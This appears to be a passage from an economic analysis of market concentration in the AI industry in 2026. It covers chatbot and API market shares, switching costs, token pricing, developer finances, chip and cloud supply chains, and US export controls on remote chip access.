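Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If the four firms instead have 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450, because squaring gives the largest firm extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, here 2.9.

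| Data | What it counts | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, a year earlier | Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT, 78% | About 6,100 | 1.6 |
| Similarweb, 2026 | Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT, 54% | About 3,700 | 2.7 |
| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Monthly chatbot users | ChatGPT, 46% | 3,000–3,100 | 3.3 |
| Graphite, September 2026 | Sessions on six chatbots | ChatGPT, 81% | 6,600–6,900 | 1.5 |
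| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Large companies' API purchases | Anthropic, 40% | 2,800–2,900 | 3.5 |

The 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. The index in every row of the table is far above 1,800. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so a merger of Gemini and Claude would add about 570 by Sensor Tower's figures.

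A high index is not illegal in itself, and its value depends on how the market is defined. Demirer and colleagues calculated it separately for each use on OpenRouter. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored almost 8,000, roughly the score of a market split 89% to 11% between two firms. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different uses.

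The consumer market is therefore highly concentrated but, by web visits, less so than a year earlier. The index also does not measure whether the same firm stays on top. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten models most used there in December had existed in February. Together they had about 30% of use in September and about 60% in December.

### Why customers stay

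Unlike most people, OpenRouter's customers can switch models with very little work. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American users relied on a single chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, counting only apps they opened at least five times in a month. In three of the four pairings Apptopia examined, people who downloaded a second chatbot then spent more time with their original one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

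ChatGPT's share of web visits could fall sharply despite this inertia because the market was growing. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visits to generative AI websites rose by 70% to 9.5 billion a month. With that growth, ChatGPT would still have about 18% more visits than before if its share fell from 77.6% to 53.7%. The growth and share figures do not cover exactly the same period, but the calculation suggests that rivals grew mainly by attracting new use. They will find this harder once most people who want a chatbot already use one.

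New Claude users have also become less likely to leave. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that 45% of them were still using it after six months, up from 25%. This is good for Anthropic, but if other AI companies are also keeping more of their new users, the whole market is becoming less contestable.

Many businesses similarly try more than one model but rely mainly on one. In Demirer and colleagues' data on companies that used models through Microsoft's cloud, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies still put over 90% of their use through a single model. Customers also upgrade within a brand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use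 of GPT-4o and Gemini barely changed.

Fideres expects switching to become harder as companies build workflows, connectors and specialised agents around one model and train their staff to use them. It compares this to SAP's business software, which companies rarely abandon after years of adapting it. The OECD adds that security worries could make switching harder still, since a company that has checked one agent's access to its systems will not want to repeat the work.

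Rapid progress at the frontier makes switching suppliers more tempting but also less worthwhile, because the current supplier may soon catch up. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, a rival offers the same quality for 30% less, and moving would cost $400,000. The move pays for itself after 16 months. If the company expects its current supplier to match the offer within four months, it should stay. The lead can therefore change often while customers mostly stay with their suppliers.

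But AI may also lower these costs. Fideres notes that a model could translate a company's workflows and connectors from one supplier's system to another's. If this became routine, the $400,000 in the example might fall to $50,000, which the company would recover in two months.

### American companies on Chinese models

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to the leading closed developers. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Customers may be staying with closed models because they distrust the developers of open ones, worry about privacy or want better support, or because the benchmarks don't measure something that matters in practice.

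Open-weight models account for a quarter of tokens but a much smaller share of revenue. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as those of closed models, they would make up only about 3% of spending.

By late 2026 some well-known American companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, but they consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

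The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. They have a reason to emphasise this, since they want companies to stop adopting the models, but even a free model can create switching costs. A company that has adapted Kimi or Qwen to its own records would have to repeat that work to switch to another model. It doesn't depend on one seller, though, because it can run the model itself or choose among competing hosts. Some open models on OpenRouter had more than 20 hosts.

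If Congress followed the chairs' advice, American developers of closed models would face less competition for government work and perhaps for the business of companies that supply the government. American open-weight models could provide some of that competition, although the best of them still trailed the best Chinese one.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Customers pay by the token, and agents have greatly increased the number of tokens customers use. If an agent uses 200 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot uses on an answer, and the price per token falls by 80%, the task still costs 40 times as much as the answer did. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude by the spring.

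The most expensive model per token can also be the cheapest per finished task. In July 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), developers' list prices for a million tokens of output ran from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook argues that these prices reveal almost nothing about what a task costs, because that depends mostly on how many steps an agent takes and how often it fails. If a customer repeats a task until it succeeds, the expected cost is

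price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens. With invented token counts and success rates, if it uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task costs $6.25. If a model priced at $6 per million tokens uses 600,000 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, a finished task costs $9. A developer can therefore charge about four times as much per token and keep its customers if its model is more reliable and uses fewer tokens.

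Lower prices alone do not seem to raise total spending much, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cuts the price of an open model by 10%, it sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue rises by only about 1%. Some of those extra sales would otherwise have gone to other hosts, so a price cut across the whole market would have a weaker effect. Bills rose mainly because customers found new and heavier uses.

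That growth slowed in the autumn. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by just 1.65% in October. Kharazian had written in an earlier letter, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), that cheaper models were pulling spending down and threatening OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth. Both companies had also cut their API prices roughly in half, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story. The summary adds that Anthropic's IPO filing put the effect of price cuts on revenue growth at about $600 million.

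A small number of heavy buyers account for much of this spending. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that median spending among the top 1% of American businesses was $7,400 per employee in July, more than 600 times what the typical company spent. Such customers can negotiate discounts and afford the engineers needed to switch models, so a developer that depends on them for revenue has less power over prices than its market share suggests.

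### Revenue without profit

Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

Reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, the developer records $100 of revenue under one method and $80 under the other. Two developers with identical sales could therefore report $70 billion and $50 billion, and the first would appear to have 58% of their combined revenue.

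Comparable figures for Anthropic are harder to find. Fideres cites a March 2026 forecast of $18 billion in revenue for the year and a loss of $14 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. According to Rijo, about 45% of Anthropic's revenue comes from its API, so it is more exposed to API price cuts than a company that sells mostly subscriptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, but that figure excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the following quarter. If its revenue had been growing until then, it received at most $40 billion, or 36%, of the $110 billion.

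High market shares have not brought profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Fideres calls such losses a bet that spending today will bring large profits later, as it did for earlier digital platforms. The losses could equally result from competition that forces developers to charge little and spend heavily on new models.

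The two explanations overlap, because a developer that expects only to survive has to invest as well. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion in a year. To earn 10% a year on that money, investors would need a lasting profit of $4.4 billion a year, or about 9% of OpenAI's revenue at its November level. Three years of such losses would require a profit margin of about 26%. Neither margin requires a monopoly, but both are far above the 1% in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045. At a 1% margin, OpenAI would need $440 billion of annual revenue to earn investors that 10% return on a single year of losses.

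OpenAI's investors are therefore betting on strong growth, some lasting power over prices, or both. The price cuts in autumn 2026 are evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have that power, since a developer whose customers could not switch to a competitor would have little reason to halve its prices while losing money.

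## Who controls chips, data centres and capital, by firm and by country

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices in autumn 2026 while losing money, but Nvidia, their main chip supplier, was selling more than ever. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. That is more than ten times OpenAI's revenue from July to September. Much of the money spent on AI therefore goes to equipment suppliers, and a developer that cannot get enough equipment will struggle to stay near the frontier.

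### From lithography machines to clouds

The OECD's figures of about 90% of graphics processors for Nvidia and 74% of the cloud market for the three largest providers are for 2023. These are the shares in 2026:

| Layer | What the figure counts | Largest supplier | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | None |
| Chip manufacture | Contract chipmakers' revenue, second quarter | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung, 5.9% |
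| AI chips | Various measures | Nvidia, 60–90% | Depends on the measure |
| Cloud | Business spending, third quarter | Amazon, 26% | Microsoft, 19% |

Japan's Nikon and Canon and China's SMEE compete with ASML only in less advanced lithography machines. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* cites experts who expect ASML to dominate the market for advanced machines for years.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Its share comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research, which counts slightly differently, found that TSMC's share rose from 69% at the end of 2024 to 73% in early 2026. Both counts include chips for phones and other products. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, because it makes the chips that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI design for themselves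 (Tom's Hardware, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026).

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary widely. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts it at about 90%, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) at around 80%, and Tom's Hardware at about 70%. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths.

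The estimates probably differ in how they treat chips that companies make for themselves. If Nvidia sells 90 of every 100 AI chips on the open market, and Google and Amazon install another 50 of their own, Nvidia has 90% of sales but only 60% of the new chips. The higher estimate better reflects Nvidia's power over companies that cannot design chips, while the lower one better reflects its influence over AI as a whole.

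Cloud computing is less concentrated than chip manufacture, which has an HHI of about 5,350. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) gives the same figure for the third quarter of 2023, and 63% for 2025. The OECD's figure of 74% and CRN's figure of 67% for the second quarter of 2026 are presumably based on narrower definitions of the market. On Haranas's figures, the HHI for cloud is about 1,350, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

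### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most cloud spending has little to do with AI, so ownership of AI chips is better evidence of who can supply developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured in basic operations per second. That was roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provided the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024.

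OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading American developer was using in December 2025, whoever owned it. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, so the estimates list xAI under SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
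| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. The five developers were using about 30% of that, and by the central estimates none of them was using as much as 10%. OpenAI had less than three times as much as xAI. Compute is therefore spread fairly evenly among the leading developers, even though a few companies own most of it.

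OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips, and extra chips for one developer would increasingly mean fewer for the others.

### Seven hundred billion dollars a year

The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. The firms spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 11% more than in the quarter before. If spending kept growing at that rate, the total for 2026 would be about $735 billion.

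OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is a lot for a company that took in $10 billion in the third quarter, but only about a fifteenth of what Epoch AI projects for the five large firms. A newcomer could rent enough compute to train a good model without building a data centre, but it could not easily build its own supply on the scale of Google's.

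In the hardware loop in Sytsma's model, a lead in AI raises income, which pays for more hardware. Spending on this scale does not yet show that the loop is at work, because the spending does not require AI to have made money first. Google and Meta can pay for much of their hardware from advertising, and OpenAI relies on investors.

### How suppliers gain power over developers

When chips are scarce, the supplier decides who gets them first. TSMC's production lines for advanced AI chips were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows only three- or fourfold. A short delay can set a developer back. If its compute normally quadruples each year and its next chips arrive three months late, then until they arrive it has 71% of the compute it had planned for.

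Nvidia can also charge far more than its chips cost to supply. 虎嗅网 reports that its best chips sell for about $30,000 each at a margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Each chip would then cost Nvidia about $7,500. If Google could make an equally good chip for twice that, it would spend $15 billion less on every million chips than a developer that buys from Nvidia. ASML has no competitor at the advanced end of its market, yet it expects a gross margin of only 51–53%, according to Tom's Hardware, so market share is a poor guide to how much a supplier can charge.

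A supplier may also own part of its customer. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A stake can protect a developer from being overcharged, because a supplier that owned 20% of a developer and overcharged it by $1 billion would lose up to $200 million on its shares. But an investor with stakes in two developers has less to gain from a price war between them, and it may learn a good deal about both.

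Vertical integration creates a conflict of interest. Google rents compute to Anthropic and also trains Gemini, which competes with Claude. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was using about a third of Google's compute, and the rest went to search, advertising and cloud customers. Google could stop renting to Anthropic and give Gemini the chips. That would weaken a competitor if Anthropic had nowhere else to go, but if Anthropic could move to Amazon, Google would mostly lose a customer for its cloud business, whose revenue had just doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter.

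### More than one place to buy

Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google and rents some from SpaceX. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy* (2026) describes a network of data centres in Indiana where Anthropic uses thousands of chips designed by Amazon. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and is developing its own chip with the chip designer Broadcom. A developer with several suppliers can threaten to switch, though moving a large training programme to a different kind of chip takes time and engineers.

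Custom chips, which companies design for their own needs, are gaining on Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. In the forecast, shipments of custom chips grow by 44.6% and those of general-purpose AI chips by 16.1%. If both rates continued, custom chips would take more than four years to reach half the market.

AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter, but Nvidia's was about 13 times as large at around the same time. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* (2026) reports that smaller rivals' chips were already winning over customers before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and that his resignation would probably help them further.

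These alternatives reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia more than they reduce concentration in the supply chain. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, using machines from ASML. A developer that switches to Google's chips also becomes dependent on a direct competitor, since Google sells a leading chatbot and Nvidia does not.

Nvidia has a reason to keep the cloud market open. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy its chips but also design their own, so Nvidia benefits from having other large customers. Neoclouds, newer companies that compete with the dominant cloud companies by renting out AI chips, design none. Neoclouds, AI developers, industrial companies and other businesses together bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October, nearly three times as much as a year before. Nvidia has helped this part of the market grow by committing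 to $102 billion of cloud and data-centre leases, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds.

### When outside money becomes scarce

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the market's fall in early November partly to worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

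Lower share prices by themselves would not stop a developer from raising money. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion needs $44 billion, about what OpenAI would lose in a year at its recent pace. It would have to sell new investors 5.2% of the company. If its value fell by a quarter, it would have to sell them 6.8%. Existing owners would dislike this but could bear it. The developer would be in trouble if investors decided that AI would never be profitable and refused to buy shares at any reasonable price. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to cut back or find a rich partner, whereas Google would not.

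Neoclouds are more exposed, because they have to build data centres before customers pay for them. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting them, and that they should bring their own capital and buildings already connected to power. If many of them failed, OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer suppliers and the big clouds would gain customers. There was little sign of widespread failures by November. Buyers other than the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for 44.1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, down from 45.3% a quarter earlier, but their spending still rose by 18%. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group expects many newcomers to the cloud market to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

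A long slump could eventually help new developers, because if the owners of chips and data centres went bankrupt, somebody could buy those assets cheaply. At first, though, a slump would probably favour companies with profits from other businesses.

### Three-quarters and one-twentieth

Ownership of compute is even more concentrated by country than by firm. The five large American companies had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and adding xAI brings their combined share to about 74%. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and that their share had fallen. Those companies' compute amounted to a little over a million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic alone was using. Smaller American companies and companies from all other countries had the remaining fifth or so. These figures count chips by the owner's nationality, and many American-owned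 chips are in data centres abroad.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That would add about a tenth to the Chinese total, so smuggling would have to be many times larger to change the total substantially. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for renting. Renting may matter more, because it lets Chinese developers legally use the newest American chips.

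Chinese developers nevertheless typically trail the American frontier by only three to six months. Their share of capability is much larger than their share of compute, partly because they learn from what the leaders have already done. They may find it harder to serve customers than to build models. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in the summer of 2026. Even if their agents are equally good, a country with a twentieth of the world's chips can run far fewer of them than a country with three-quarters.

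Few developers elsewhere compete near the frontier. The best known is Mistral, in France. The OECD estimates that American AI investment in 2025 was more than twice that of the other OECD countries, and expects the difference to grow.

### The American chip controls

The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China and does not permit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips there. Tighter controls also interrupted exports of the weaker H20. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. US policy has also loosened, and in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, which is stronger than the H20.

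The controls on shipping chips left a gap. A Chinese company could rent American chips in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

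- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt.
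- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have restricted AI chips made abroad.

Although the rule is directed at China, the exemption could also strengthen American cloud companies in Southeast Asia. A local company in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence that Amazon or Microsoft may not need.

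Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. If each new model is three months behind the frontier at release, and the lag grows until the next one, Moonshot would be six months behind on average with six months between releases, and nine with a year between them. This is optimistic, because it assumes Moonshot can still come within three months of the frontier with far less compute. But the expected doubling is for a complete loss of access, and some data centres may get licences or keep serving Chinese customers with chips they already own.

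Chinese chips could eventually make up part of the loss. Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Even if each one matched an H100, they would provide about 9% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The controls may also help Huawei develop faster by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia. In that case, the controls would widen the gap in compute for some years but make China less dependent on American suppliers in the long run.

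### Using AI without building it

People in Singapore use Claude far more than the country's population would suggest, but its newest research supercomputer is too small to train a frontier model. It has just over 1,500 Nvidia H200 chips, and the national facility serves more than 9,000 public researchers. Epoch AI counts an H200 as about equal to an H100, so the machine has roughly a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Under the new rule, Singapore needs American licences to buy many more chips.

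A country in this position can partly protect itself by downloading open-weight models. If an American company stopped serving Singapore, hospitals and ministries there could run Kimi or Qwen on chips they already had. They would lose little in the first few months, since the best open models are close behind the closed ones, but the loss would then grow. If leading developers' compute kept quadrupling every year and the country's stock of chips stayed fixed, its compute relative to theirs would fall to a sixteenth of the original level in two years.

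Such a country is a well-protected customer rather than an independent pole. It can have comparable capability for a while, but other countries decide whether it keeps that capability two years later. An alliance could do better than a single state. In Europe, the Netherlands has ASML and France has Mistral, though they would still need someone to manufacture the chips.

China comes much closer to being a pole, because it trains its own models and designs and makes chips of its own. Without American chips and models, its developers would probably fall further behind, but they would keep producing new models. The United States has the strongest position, but its developers depend on factories in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands. If those supplies stopped, the country would still own about three-quarters of the world's existing AI compute, enough to stay ahead for years,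 but it would struggle to add more.
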